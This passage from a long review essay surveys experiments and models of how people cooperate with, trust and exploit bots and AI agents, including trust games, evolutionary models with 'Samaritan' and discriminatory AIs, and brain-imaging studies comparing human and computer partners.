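Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, found a partly different result. In their laboratory experiment, people played prisoner's dilemmas with each other or with an artificial agent that behaved like a human. They cooperated as often with the agent as with a human in one-shot games, but less often in repeated games. The researchers combined these choices with people's stated beliefs and found that those who expected the other player to cooperate were more likely to defect against the agent than against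 a human, even though the agent played on behalf of a person.

The lack of a gap in one-shot games contradicts the view, which Anwar and Georgalos reported, that the machine penalty is clearest in those games. The gap may have been absent because the agent had a human beneficiary. Karpus and colleagues told most participants nothing about where the AI's earnings went, so those participants could assume that defecting hurt nobody. But a beneficiary can't be the whole explanation, because the gap reappeared when the same kind of agent played repeatedly.

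The repeated games had a fixed number of rounds, which makes exploitation tempting because nobody can retaliate after the last one. A player who cares only about money therefore defects in the last round. A player who expects the partner to do this gains by defecting one round earlier, and so on back toward the start. People usually cooperate for a while anyway, so each player must judge when to stop. Someone who feels no obligation to a bot may stop sooner. People may also expect a bot to be slower to retaliate. Either way, the experiment supports Karpus and colleagues on the motive but casts doubt on how widely the gap appears in one-shot games.

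### What people expect from language models and feel toward robots

The AI in these experiments was a simple program, and people may have different expectations of a chatbot they know by name. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested this with a number-guessing game called the beauty contest. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, which is split if players tie.

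A player who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, should choose a number well below 50. A player who expects the others to have worked this out should go lower still. If everyone follows this reasoning to the end, they all choose zero, and nobody can do better by switching. A low choice therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason carefully.

In April 2024, 72 students played against other students and then against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. They chose 29 on average against humans and 23 against the models. The share choosing zero rose from 4 per cent against humans to 15 per cent against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

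Both models chose 50, so the students overestimated them. This did not hurt the students' chances, because any number below 50 would have won. Part of the shift may also reflect practice, since everyone played against humans first. When the researchers left out the session in which students played the three-player game earliest, the difference in averages shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

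The beauty contest can't show whether people would exploit a language model, because the prize is fixed and kindness doesn't increase it. But it gives no sign that people expect language models to be worse partners than humans. A few of these students expected them to be more cooperative than humans, and that expectation would make defecting more tempting in a prisoner's dilemma.

Emotions toward robots are a better clue to why people exploit them. In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) had first players in the standard trust game face a human, a robot, or a robot whose earnings went to another participant. The robots were software that returned amounts human players had returned after the same investment.

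People invested almost the same amount in each condition, at $6.01 with a human, $6.11 with a robot that earned money for nobody and $6.18 with a robot that earned money for someone. If people invested largely out of generosity, they should have invested less in the robot that benefited nobody. With about 80 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to roughly a dollar, but the result suggests that first players invest mainly because they expect a return. It also fits the finding by Karpus and colleagues that first players trusted an AI as readily as a human.

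People's feelings about the outcome depended on whether another person stood to gain and on who had made the decision. When a human received the partner's earnings, first players who invested little felt guiltier than those who invested a lot. When the partner was a robot playing for nobody, investment and guilt were unrelated. Gratitude for a good return and anger at a bad one were stronger when a human had decided how much to send back than when a robot had, even if the robot was playing for a person. Contentment and frustration depended mainly on people's own earnings, and much less on the type of partner.

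So naming a human beneficiary can restore guilt without restoring much gratitude. Someone dealing with a company's bot might feel bad about cheating the company but feel little need to return a favour from the bot. Schniter and colleagues did not test whether the emotions change later behaviour. Everyone played only once, and the robots were always second players, so nobody could exploit a robot that had trusted them.

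### Who receives the bot's money?

Researchers have often left this question open. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) examined the instructions in 160 experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. Nine gave the money to a person, either the programmer or someone uninvolved. The rest told participants that the machine earned the money or that nobody did.

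Their own experiment varied only this information. Of the 1,198 participants in the United States, 899 made decisions. Each chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one better for themselves and one better for the partner. Some played a dictator game, while others chose after the partner had made a kind or unkind first move. The machine imitated human first moves.

| Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
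|---|---|
| The human partner | 29.9% |
| Another participant, through a machine | 24.3% |
| The programmer, through a machine | 23.5% |
| Participants received no information | 14.5% |
| The machine | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

Naming a human recipient thus closed most, but not all, of the gap between machines and people. It made no significant difference whether the recipient was an uninvolved participant or the programmer, who was one of the researchers and put the money into the research budget.

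Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much people would sacrifice for a partner who had less than they did. They give each player's earnings a share of the decision-maker's concern: β for the partner's and 1 − β for their own. Giving up an amount x to raise the partner's earnings by £1 is worthwhile as long as

(1 − β)x ≤ β, so the most a person will give up is β/(1 − β).

Participants would give up about 53 pence for a human partner (β = 0.35) and about 31 pence for a machine with a human recipient (β ≈ 0.25). They would give up almost nothing for the other machines (β close to zero). When participants already had less than the partner, they would give up almost nothing for any partner, human or machine.

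The amount given up per pound is the same quantity as w in the trust game, where repaying required a w of at least 0.43. von Schenk and colleagues' average participant would therefore repay a human but exploit a machine, even one that played for a person, though that case came closer to the threshold. The comparison is rough, because the participants and stakes differed and people vary widely around the average. But it shows how naming a beneficiary could make people noticeably kinder and still leave many willing to exploit a bot, as Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found.

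Reciprocity followed a similar pattern. A kind first move made people care more about the earnings of a human, or of a machine that earned money for a human. If the machine had no human beneficiary, its first move made no difference.

The researchers classified 55 per cent of participants whose partner's money went to nobody as "spiteful", compared with 11 per cent of those with human partners. Spiteful participants prefer to be ahead of their partner, which seems to clash with the stag hunt result. But the label means little when nobody receives the partner's money, because leaving the machine with less hurts no one. Only a small fraction of people gave up their own money to reduce what a machine received.

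People who received no information behaved much like those who knew that the machine kept the money. Afterwards, 42 per cent of them wrote that nobody received the money. When the researchers showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, only 18 per cent thought that nobody received it. These people were also much more likely than players to guess that the experimenters kept the money, at 21 per cent compared with 4 per cent.

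Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players believed what suited them, because being selfish is easier if they think nobody loses. The comparison with onlookers supports this, but players described their beliefs only after choosing, so some may have acted selfishly first and adopted the belief later as an excuse.

These results change how much of the earlier research should be interpreted. If most experiments don't tell participants what happens to the machine's earnings, many will assume that no one benefits from them. Some of the gap in generosity that Zhou and colleagues measured may therefore arise because participants think no one will receive the money, rather than because they dislike machines. The smaller gap that remains when a person does receive the money is a better measure of the machine's own effect.

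### How much of the giving is confusion?

Nearly one in ten choices favoured the machine even when nobody received its money. Some of these choices may be errors, like some of the cooperation in the Duffy experiment.

Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers*, examined this in three preregistered studies, one with a dictator game (468 people) and two with public goods games (313 each). Participants who gave more to a computer also gave more to humans. Those who gave to the computer said they had acted as if they were playing with people. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that giving results from both confusion and real concern for others.

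However, someone who treats a computer like a person may know exactly what each choice pays and still apply their habit of sharing with people. Experiments that measure only whether people give to a computer cannot distinguish this habit from a mistake about the payoffs.

Economists also disagree about how to measure understanding. Wang and colleagues required participants in their public goods experiments to pass a quiz about the incentives before playing. They found that at most 4 per cent misunderstood the game and argued that confusion could not explain cooperation. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 per cent of participants in one of these experiments answered a different comprehension question wrongly after passing the quiz. They also saw signs of confusion in how people contributed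 when playing with computers. Participants who can calculate a payoff well enough to pass a quiz may still not see which choice earns the most.

Confusion is less of a problem for measuring the gap between how people treat humans and bots than for measuring how much they give. If it leads equally many people to repay a human and an AI, it raises both figures and leaves the difference unchanged. In the trust game of Karpus and colleagues, it could then explain some of the 34 per cent who repaid the AI, but not why the share who repaid a human was 41 percentage points higher. Their participants also had to work out payoffs correctly before playing, and nearly half of those who began the study failed such checks. Confusion could still hide some exploitation, because the results don't distinguish people who repay a bot by mistake from those who mean to be kind.

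### Does exploiting a bot wrong anyone?

One could argue that exploiting a bot is not wrong, because a program has no feelings to hurt and no use for money. Most people seem to agree about the money. In a survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues describe, participants rated their agreement that machines need or desire money at 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans. Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting an AI without feelings may often be the rational choice.

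If a program earns money for nobody, it makes little sense to call repaying it kind or keeping the money selfish. When a second player repays such a program in the trust game, the only human involved ends up with 70 points instead of 100, and the program's 70 points benefit no one. If the program's points go to a person, repaying raises the total that people receive from 100 to 140. If the player keeps the money, that person loses 70 points so that the player can gain 30.

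Most bots outside the laboratory resemble the second case. A company earns money from its chatbot, and a self-driving car waiting to join a line of traffic may have a passenger inside. The agent stuck on the scanned receipts was working for another department, whose staff may have to sort the receipts by hand if the accountant doesn't help. She may never meet those colleagues, and dealing with the agent makes it easy to forget them. People may readily overlook whoever a bot is working for when they gain from it, as did the players who decided that nobody received the machine's money.

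People may also behave worse with a machine because no person is facing them. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018) reports two experiments with 866 people, in which participants cheated significantly more for money when dealing with a machine than with a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference. If the experimenters supplied the money in both cases, participants were cheating the same people either way, so the lack of a victim can't explain why they cheated more with a machine.

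Karpus and colleagues were concerned about how exploiting bots affects cooperation, which is a separate question from whether a bot can be wronged. Their AI only reproduced how often people had cooperated, and nobody needs to think that it suffered. A driver who never lets self-driving cars merge gains a few seconds by delaying the cars' passengers, and publicity about how considerate the cars are could encourage more drivers to do the same. If the cars learn from how people treat them, they may also become less cooperative, and human drivers would then lose the benefit of considerate cars.

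## Why would social instincts that evolved among humans extend to machines?

In the trust game of Karpus and colleagues, a third of second players gave up some of their own payoff to repay an AI, although they would play with it only once. One explanation is that people evolved to return help and respond this way even when the helper is a program. Experiments support that idea only weakly. Biology explains more clearly when helping a bot would benefit the helper, and most bots today do not meet those conditions.

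### What makes cooperation pay

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a cooperator as someone who bears a cost c so that another individual receives a benefit b, both measured in genetic or cultural reproductive success. Defectors receive benefits but bear no cost, so where everyone meets everyone else they replace the cooperators, even though a population of only cooperators would do best. Cooperation lasts only if enough of the benefit returns to cooperators or to copies of their genes.

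Natural selection can favour helping relatives because they share genes, which biologists call kin selection. It does so when r > c/b, where r is the probability that the two share a gene by descent, c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient. For full brothers r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. A bot has no genes, so r is zero and helping it cannot satisfy the rule, however small the cost.

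Direct reciprocity can work between non-relatives if there is a good enough chance w that the same two will meet again. Nowak's condition is w > c/b, which is the earlier threshold for repeated games with T = b, R = b − c and P = 0. A bot can meet this condition if it remembers what a person did and acts on it. Suppose sorting the receipts takes the accountant twenty minutes (c), and the agent would repay her with work that saves her two hours (b). Helping is then worthwhile if the chance of another exchange is above one in six. But if the agent will do her accounts whether or not she helps, she has nothing to gain by helping. Under tit for tat, a single accidental defection can set off a long run of retaliation. A bot can avoid this by using a generous version that Nowak describes, which forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or five times in six in this example.

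In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a reputation for helping others. This can sustain cooperation if the probability q of knowing someone's reputation exceeds c/b. Software can easily record how people behave and pass those records on, but they affect a person's reputation only if others care how she treats machines. If the accountant's colleagues think no less of her for ignoring the agent, her reputation won't suffer even if all of them hear about it.

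Partner choice, a related mechanism outside Nowak's five rules, can also favour cooperation. If helping raises someone's chance of winning a partnership worth b by an amount p, the helper gains on average when p > c/b, where c is what the helper gives up. Researchers have begun to test this with language models, but most commercial bots cannot turn a user away, while users can easily switch bots. Companies therefore compete to make bots agreeable, and users have little incentive to be kind to them.

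Punishment can also make selfishness unprofitable, if the expected penalty exceeds what a person would give up by cooperating. But it raises a second dilemma, because the punisher usually loses something too and everyone would rather leave the job to someone else. A bot could punish without minding the loss, but its owner might object, since a company that lets its chatbot penalise rude customers may lose them.

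Nowak's other two rules concern population structure. Cooperators can survive in clusters if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours, and competition between groups can favour them if b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups.

Players in an anonymous one-shot game are unrelated, will not meet again and cannot learn each other's reputations. Yet three quarters of second players repaid a human partner, so even kindness between people in the laboratory needs an explanation other than kinship, reciprocity or reputation. The usual explanation is that people bring to the game responses that served them well elsewhere.

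### The mismatch argument

Some researchers think that these responses are innate and that machines set them off too. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass made the best-known case for this in the 1990s. As Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. For almost all of human evolution, only living creatures, and mostly other people, showed rich social behaviour.
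2. Quick reactions to complex social situations were useful, so people evolved automatic responses to social cues such as praise.
3. Machines have given such cues for only a few decades, which is too short a time for evolution to have produced a different response to them.
4. A machine that gives social cues therefore sets off the responses that evolved for people, even in someone who knows that it is a machine.

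Reeves and Nass distinguished social responses to computers from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as a conscious belief that takes effort to maintain. On their account, a person can sincerely deny that a computer has feelings and still be polite to it.

The second premise is too weak to support the argument, because people can easily overrule some automatic responses. The third rules out genetic change but not learning. A child who ducks when a train on screen rushes toward the camera soon learns not to. Reeves and Nass answered that age and knowledge made no difference in any group they had tested, a claim that makes their theory easy to test.

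The main rival view is that people cooperate out of learned habit. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so they carry it over without thinking into unusual settings such as a laboratory game. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* objects that people must first notice that the new setting resembles the old one, which may take some effort. The resemblance is weaker with a bot, so the habit may not start at all. Another possibility is that people work out what benefits them.

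| Account | One-shot game with a known bot | Effect of experience with bots |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved response to cues | Cooperation near the human level, if the bot gives enough social cues | None |
| Learned habit | More cooperation the more the bot resembles a familiar partner | Changes with what people learn about bots |
| Calculation | No cooperation | Fewer mistakes |

None of these accounts fully explains the trust game results. People repaid an AI less than half as often as they repaid a human, which is evidence against an automatic response, although the AI did not talk and gave few cues of any kind that could trigger one. Calculation cannot explain why some players repaid the AI at all, unless they were confused or were following a principle such as treating others as they would like to be treated. Learned habit fits best, but partly because it is the vaguest of the three.

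### Are people polite to computers?

Nass and his colleagues tested their theory, Computers Are Social Actors, by taking findings about how people treat each other and replacing one of the people with a computer. Chugunova and Sele noted in their review that participants returned favours to computers. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on animated on-screen helpers, reports that participants also cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team than with one on the other team.

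People give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about himself than when somebody else asks about him. The politeness experiment, published in 1994, tested whether they do the same for a computer. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave it 5.6 on average, and the others gave it 4.5. *Mobile Health Interventions* reports that participants denied having been polite when interviewed afterwards, as one would expect if the response is unconscious.

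But each group had only ten people. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, following the original scripts, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. With a sample that large, a true difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation is unlikely. The original difference was roughly one and a half.

Heyselaar concludes that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new. She points out that researchers found similar effects with a talking navigation system in 2005, a robot asking for directions in 2016 and the voice assistant Alexa, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or with robots in 2021. This is a reasonable guess, but she sorted the studies into new and familiar technology after she knew their results, and few people in 2003 can have been used to chatbots. A simpler possibility is that the 1994 result was largely luck. Her participants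 may also have assumed that the two computers were connected and been equally polite to both.

Whichever explanation is right, the result counts against the claim that everyone responds this way regardless of experience. It is weaker evidence about current chatbots, because the computer in the experiment had no voice or face and never called itself "I", while a modern chatbot converses fluently. A weaker version of the mismatch argument, in which the response needs strong cues and can fade, is consistent with Heyselaar's result but would be hard to distinguish from learned habit.

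### Watching eyes

A pair of eyes is among the simplest social cues. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes the evolutionary legacy hypothesis, which holds that people react to a picture of eyes as if their reputation were at stake, although a picture cannot see them or tell anyone what they did. In a well-known experiment in a university tea room, people paid more for their drinks when the picture above the honesty box showed eyes than when it showed flowers.

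In one laboratory experiment, half of the players in a public goods game saw images on their screens of Kismet, an MIT robot that looks plainly mechanical apart from its eyes. They contributed 29 per cent more than players who did not see it. The result would fit the mismatch argument well, since everyone could see that Kismet was a machine and that a picture of it could do nothing.

Later evidence casts doubt on the idea that images of eyes make people more generous. The British Psychological Society summarises two meta-analyses of eye images and similar cues, one of 26 experiments on how much people gave and one of 27 experiments, with nearly 20,000 participants, on whether they gave anything. Neither found an effect. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, an experiment with 355 people, eye images did not increase giving in a dictator game, but neither did real observation. This makes the experiment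 weaker evidence against the effect, because if a real observer doesn't change how much people give in this game, a picture probably won't either, even if eye images do affect giving elsewhere.

Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, defends the tea-room result, which he helped to produce. He argues that the failures come from artificial tasks such as the dictator game, and that studies resembling the original have found an effect. Pictures of eyes may also be better at preventing bad behaviour than at encouraging generosity. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found a 35 per cent reduction in antisocial behaviour. Kismet, however, appeared in the kind of laboratory game where the effect is least reliable.

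Even a solid Kismet result would have limited bearing on kindness to bots, because the players gave their money to other people, not to the robot. At most, a machine's face might make someone behave better toward the humans in the group.

### Rats that free robots

Animals offer a different kind of test, because nobody can have taught them conventions about robots. Quinn, Schuster and colleagues (2018), in *When Rats Rescue Robots*, trained eight rats to press a lever that freed a trapped cagemate. They then introduced two rat-sized wheeled robots. An experimenter steered one by remote control so that it followed the rats, played with their toys and freed them when they were trapped. The other only moved back and forth or in loops.

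When both robots were trapped, the rats freed at least one of them in 76 per cent of trials. Seven of the eight rats freed the helpful robot more often, but the preference was slight. The median rat opened the door for the helpful robot in 53 per cent of trials and for the other in 47 per cent.

The rats had already opened the same kind of door many times for a cagemate, so they may have carried on doing what had been rewarding before. Quinn and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but point out that it does not explain the preference for the helpful robot. That preference might reflect reciprocity, but the helpful robot had also been better company, so a rat that wanted to play would have had reason to free it first. Testing the rats with an empty cage or a motionless robot would have shown how much of the behaviour was habit. Science in the Classroom's *Rats to the rescue!*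 describes an earlier experiment in which rats freed trapped cagemates but did not open cages that were empty or held a toy rat. *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats* notes that researchers still disagree about whether rats free each other out of empathy or because they want company.

The robots had no face, legs or rat smell, so movement and helpful behaviour may be enough to draw a social response from a mammal. This supports only the first half of the mismatch argument. It cannot support the second half, that the response persists in someone who knows the robot is a machine, because rats do not know this.

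### Models of populations that include AIs

If instinct doesn't reliably make people kind to bots, designers could instead try to build bots that make cooperation advantageous. Researchers have explored this with evolutionary models, which use calculations and computer simulations without real people. The "humans" in these models are simple strategies that spread when they score higher than others.

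In Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, some members of the population are AIs of one of two kinds. Samaritan AIs help everyone. Discriminatory AIs help cooperators and refuse to help defectors. The preprint, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, gives the equations. From time to time, a person compares their earnings with those of another member of the population and copies that member's strategy with probability

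1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings)),

where the difference is what the other earns minus what the person earns. When β is zero, people copy at random. When it is large, they almost always copy whoever earns more.

Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, and let α be the share of AIs in a very large population where anyone can meet anyone. Discriminatory AIs help cooperators but not defectors, so a cooperator loses c in every encounter but gains b whenever it meets an AI. Cooperating therefore yields an average of αb − c more per encounter than defecting, and it spreads if α > c/b. This has the same form as Nowak's rule for reputation, except that only the AIs act on reputation.

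Samaritan AIs help defectors too, so a cooperator always earns less than a defector, by the cost of cooperating, c. Cooperation can still spread because people sometimes copy the AIs. In the equations, everyone cooperates once the AIs' share of the population, α, exceeds 1 − e^(−βc), where β is how strongly earnings influence whom people copy. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, that share is about 10 per cent if β is 0.1, 63 per cent if β is 1 and 99 per cent if β is 5. Discriminatory AIs need 50 per cent at all three values. Fewer Samaritans than discriminatory AIs are therefore needed when people pay little attention to earnings, but more are needed when earnings matter a lot to them.

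Zimmaro and colleagues also found that, when people can tell AIs from humans, cooperation rises if people ignore how much the AIs earn. This makes sense for Samaritan AIs, which earn less than defectors, so people who compare earnings are unlikely to copy them. In the main model, discriminatory AIs always recognise correctly whether someone will cooperate, an advantage real AIs would lack.

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, found by contrast that AIs that always contributed to the common pot did not make the players in their model any more cooperative. The two models give different results because Hintze and Adami's players never copy an AI. Strategies spread only through the players' own earnings, and a player gains just as much by keeping a dollar whatever the others contribute. When players could control the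 AIs, they made the AIs contribute but kept defecting themselves.

AIs that copied the player did change behaviour. If each of the k other members of the group is a copying AI with probability ρ, cooperation pays once the multiplier r on the common pot satisfies

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

The earlier example had four players and a doubled pot, so each dollar returned only 50 cents to the contributor. If one of the other three players is an AI that matches the contribution, the two dollars become four and the contributor gets the dollar back. With two such AIs, the contributor gets back $1.50, a gain of 50 cents. This is direct reciprocity within a single round, and it requires the AI to have information about what the player will do. It's also unclear whom the AI should copy when several people behave differently.

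Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call models of this kind highly stylised. They note that the models usually treat AIs as independent, whereas a single company may run many of them in its own interest. In both models, people are as willing to cooperate with an AI as with a human. Neither model includes someone who cooperates with people but defects against machines, as many of Karpus and colleagues' second players seem to have done. Such a person would profit from every Samaritan AI without losing the cooperation of other people.

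## What do brain, body and hormone studies show?

People report feeling less guilty about exploiting a bot than about exploiting a person, but they say so after choosing, when they may be justifying themselves. Recordings of the brain and body during a game avoid this problem. They suggest that people think less about a computer's intentions than about a person's, and that a computer's unfair offers upset them less. But the experiments are small, and most of the researchers were studying how people deal with each other and included a computer only for comparison.

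### The computer as a control

Most of these experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to show where the brain is working harder. A player who receives an offer in the scanner reads a number, thinks about money and presses a button, all of which affect the signal. She does the same things when she plays with a computer, so researchers subtract the activity in that game from the activity in the game with a human, and attribute the difference to the social side of the game.

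Subtracting the response to a computer from the response to a human isolates the social response only if people don't treat the computer socially. Suppose the social response has a strength of 10 with a human and 4 with a computer. The subtraction gives 6, which understates the response to the human and hides the response to the computer.

Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023), in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, tested whether a computer is a suitable control. Outside a scanner, 41 men played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents: a supposed human, a computer and a roulette wheel. All three followed the same program. The participant always moved first, and the program answered cooperation with cooperation 67 per cent of the time and defection with defection 90 per cent of the time. The men also rated each opponent from 1 to 7 on its ability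 to plan and act (agency) and to feel (experience).

| Opponent | Cooperative choices out of 30 | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Computer | 12.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Roulette wheel | 9.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Cogoni and colleagues concluded that the men had anthropomorphised the computer, which would make it a poor non-social control. But self-interest could produce the same choices. Mutual cooperation paid €2 each and mutual defection €1 each, while a lone defector got €3 and the partner nothing. Against this program, cooperating earned an average of 0.67 × €2 = €1.34, and defecting earned 0.9 × €1 + 0.1 × €3 = €1.20. A player who cared only about money therefore had reason to cooperate, because the program's choices depended on his. A real roulette wheel's results would not depend on his choice, so defecting against it would always earn €1 more than cooperating.

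The men may have expected the computer to respond to their moves without thinking of it as a person. The computer's ratings fit this explanation, since they were higher than the wheel's for agency but not for the ability to feel.

Cogoni and colleagues suggest telling participants how the computer chooses, or replacing the computer with a roulette wheel. Either change would make the control less social, but also more predictable than a human. A difference in brain activity might then reflect how hard the partner is to predict rather than whether the partner is a person.

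### Thinking about a partner's intentions

An early imaging study has this problem. McCabe, Houser and colleagues (2001), in *A Functional Imaging Study of Cooperation in Two-Person Reciprocal Exchange*, scanned people playing trust games for money with humans and with a computer. In the seven who consistently tried to cooperate with the human, parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were more active with the human than with the computer. Five others who did not cooperate showed no significant difference in prefrontal activity.

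McCabe and colleagues predicted that cooperating requires people to work out what a partner is thinking. But participants knew the probabilities that governed the computer's moves, so they had much less to work out. The contrast between cooperators and non-cooperators is also weak evidence, because a scan of five people would detect only a very large difference.

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others think, want or intend. Neuroscientists associate it mainly with the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear. In *The neural correlates of theory of mind within interpersonal interactions* (2004), Rilling, Sanfey and colleagues scanned people as they learned what supposed human and computer partners had decided in ultimatum games and prisoner's dilemmas. The two games activated largely the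 same areas, including those associated with theory of mind. Computer partners activated some of these areas too, though mostly less strongly than human partners did.

So people may use some of the same mental processes with a computer, but less intensively. A review of neuroscience research with robots, *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"*, describes a similar result from a game of stone-paper-scissors. Both theory-of-mind regions were less active when participants believed they were playing a robot, as was the hypothalamus, which releases the hormone oxytocin. Because the researchers tightly controlled the game, the review attributes the difference to participants' beliefs about their opponent.

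In *Can Machines Think?*, Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008) compared four increasingly human-like partners. Before entering the scanner, 20 men sat at a table with a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed keys, a child-sized humanoid robot called BARTHOC Jr. and a man. They then played 90 games with each. The partners' moves were random, but the participants believed the partners were making real decisions.

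Activity in the medial frontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction was lowest with the laptop and rose with the Lego arms, the humanoid and the man, in that order. In and around the right temporoparietal junction, the active area covered 664 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) with the laptop, 1,123 with the Lego arms, 1,206 with the humanoid and 2,602 with the man. The size of an active area is only a rough guide to the strength of a response, but by this measure the humanoid was much closer to the Lego arms than to the man.

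Participants also enjoyed the game more and judged their partner more intelligent the more human-like the partner was. Some talked to the humanoid or insulted it during the briefing, and a few waved to it afterwards. Nobody did any of this with the laptop or the Lego arms.

They nevertheless cooperated about 40 per cent of the time with all four partners. But this game was unlikely to show that thinking more about a partner's mind makes people kinder, even if it does. Two cooperators received 20 points each and two defectors received nothing. If only one player defected, the defector got 20 points and the cooperator 10. Defecting never earned a player more points than cooperating, so the game was not a prisoner's dilemma by the usual definition. Its only possible advantage was to put the player ahead of the partner. Krach and colleagues also told the men to beat their partner and to reach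 a high score, so that they would use the two buttons about equally.

Sakaiya, Shiraito and colleagues (2013), in *Neural correlate of human reciprocity in social interactions*, varied the partner's label and behaviour separately. Each of 26 volunteers played four repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 20 to 23 rounds. The partner was described as either a human or a computer, and either played tit for tat or chose at random. Participants were told the partner's label but not its strategy.

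Participants cooperated in 64 per cent of rounds with supposed humans and 53 per cent with computers. The partner's behaviour made a bigger difference, with 74 per cent cooperation against tit for tat and 43 per cent against random play. Participants were also more likely to correctly judge whether a partner was responding to their choices if they believed it was human. This is consistent with people trying harder to understand a human partner. It could put bots at a disadvantage, because a bot gains nothing from returning favours if people don't notice.

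The scans also showed activity in the left amygdala, a brain region linked to emotion, when participants and partners they believed were human cooperated with each other, and when participants exploited computers. Amygdala activity alone can't show enjoyment, but perhaps people enjoy both cooperating with a person and taking advantage of a machine, which would fit the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues observed.

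### Unfair offers

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) looked for the emotions behind refusals. They scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to ten offers from supposed humans and ten identical offers from a computer. Each offer divided $10, and half were even splits. Participants accepted every even split. From supposed humans, they refused about half of the $2 offers and about 60 per cent of the $1 offers, significantly more than when the same offers came from a computer.

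Unfair offers from supposed humans increased activity in the anterior insula, a region that earlier studies had linked to anger and disgust. Activity was lower when the unfair offers came from the computer. It was higher for $1 offers than for $2 offers, and higher before a refusal than before an acceptance. Sanfey and colleagues concluded that people refuse unfair offers partly out of anger at being treated unfairly, and that a computer provokes less of this anger.

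People with more activity in the right insula also refused more of the unfair offers. The correlation was 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. But with only 19 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.75, so the data are consistent with anything from no link to a strong one.

Inferring a feeling from an active brain region, which neuroscientists call reverse inference, is risky. The insula can be active when people are angry, but also when they are in pain, hungry or thirsty. Suppose it is active 80 per cent of the time when people are angry and 40 per cent of the time when they are not. A researcher who considered anger 50 per cent likely before the scan should, on seeing the insula active, raise that probability to only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent.

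Skin conductance rises when people are emotionally aroused, because sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. Van 't Wout, Kahn and colleagues (2006), in *Affective state and decision-making in the Ultimatum Game*, recorded it in 30 students. It was higher for unfair offers and was associated with refusing them, but only when the offers came from humans. Skin conductance can't distinguish anger from other kinds of arousal, but its weaknesses differ from those of the scans, so together they make it more plausible that people respond less emotionally to computers.

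It is less clear whether arousal causes the refusals. Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2010), in *Are irrational reactions to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?*, had 34 people respond to offers from a supposed human, sometimes for themselves and sometimes on behalf of the next participant. Participants refused 36 per cent of offers to themselves and 38 per cent of those to the other person. When they refused the most unfair offers, their skin conductance was higher if their own money was at stake, but not if it was the other person's. They still rated unfair offers to the other person as unpleasant, though less so than unfair offers to themselves.

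People can evidently refuse an unfair offer without much arousal, perhaps because they follow a rule about fairness. So when they accept more unfair offers from a computer, they may be less angry, or they may think the rule doesn't apply to it. A machine might also make people less angry but still break a rule they want to enforce, which could help reconcile the scans with Dolan's report that people punished unfair machines as often as unfair humans.

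### Looking for trust in the brain

Body sensors could let engineers track trust continuously, whereas a questionnaire interrupts a driver or pilot and captures trust only at that moment. According to Li and colleagues, people who trust an automated system more tend to have lower skin conductance, which suggests they are calmer or under less mental strain. But drivers might also be calm because they are bored or have not noticed the system's mistakes.

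Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, reviewed eleven studies that varied how trustworthy an automated system was and recorded brain activity. Most used electroencephalography (EEG), which records through electrodes on the scalp. The tasks ranged from spotting knives in X-rayed luggage to supervising a vehicle that detected obstacles. At least four studies found a difference in activity at the crown of the head, but the other differences were scattered from the forehead to the back of the skull.

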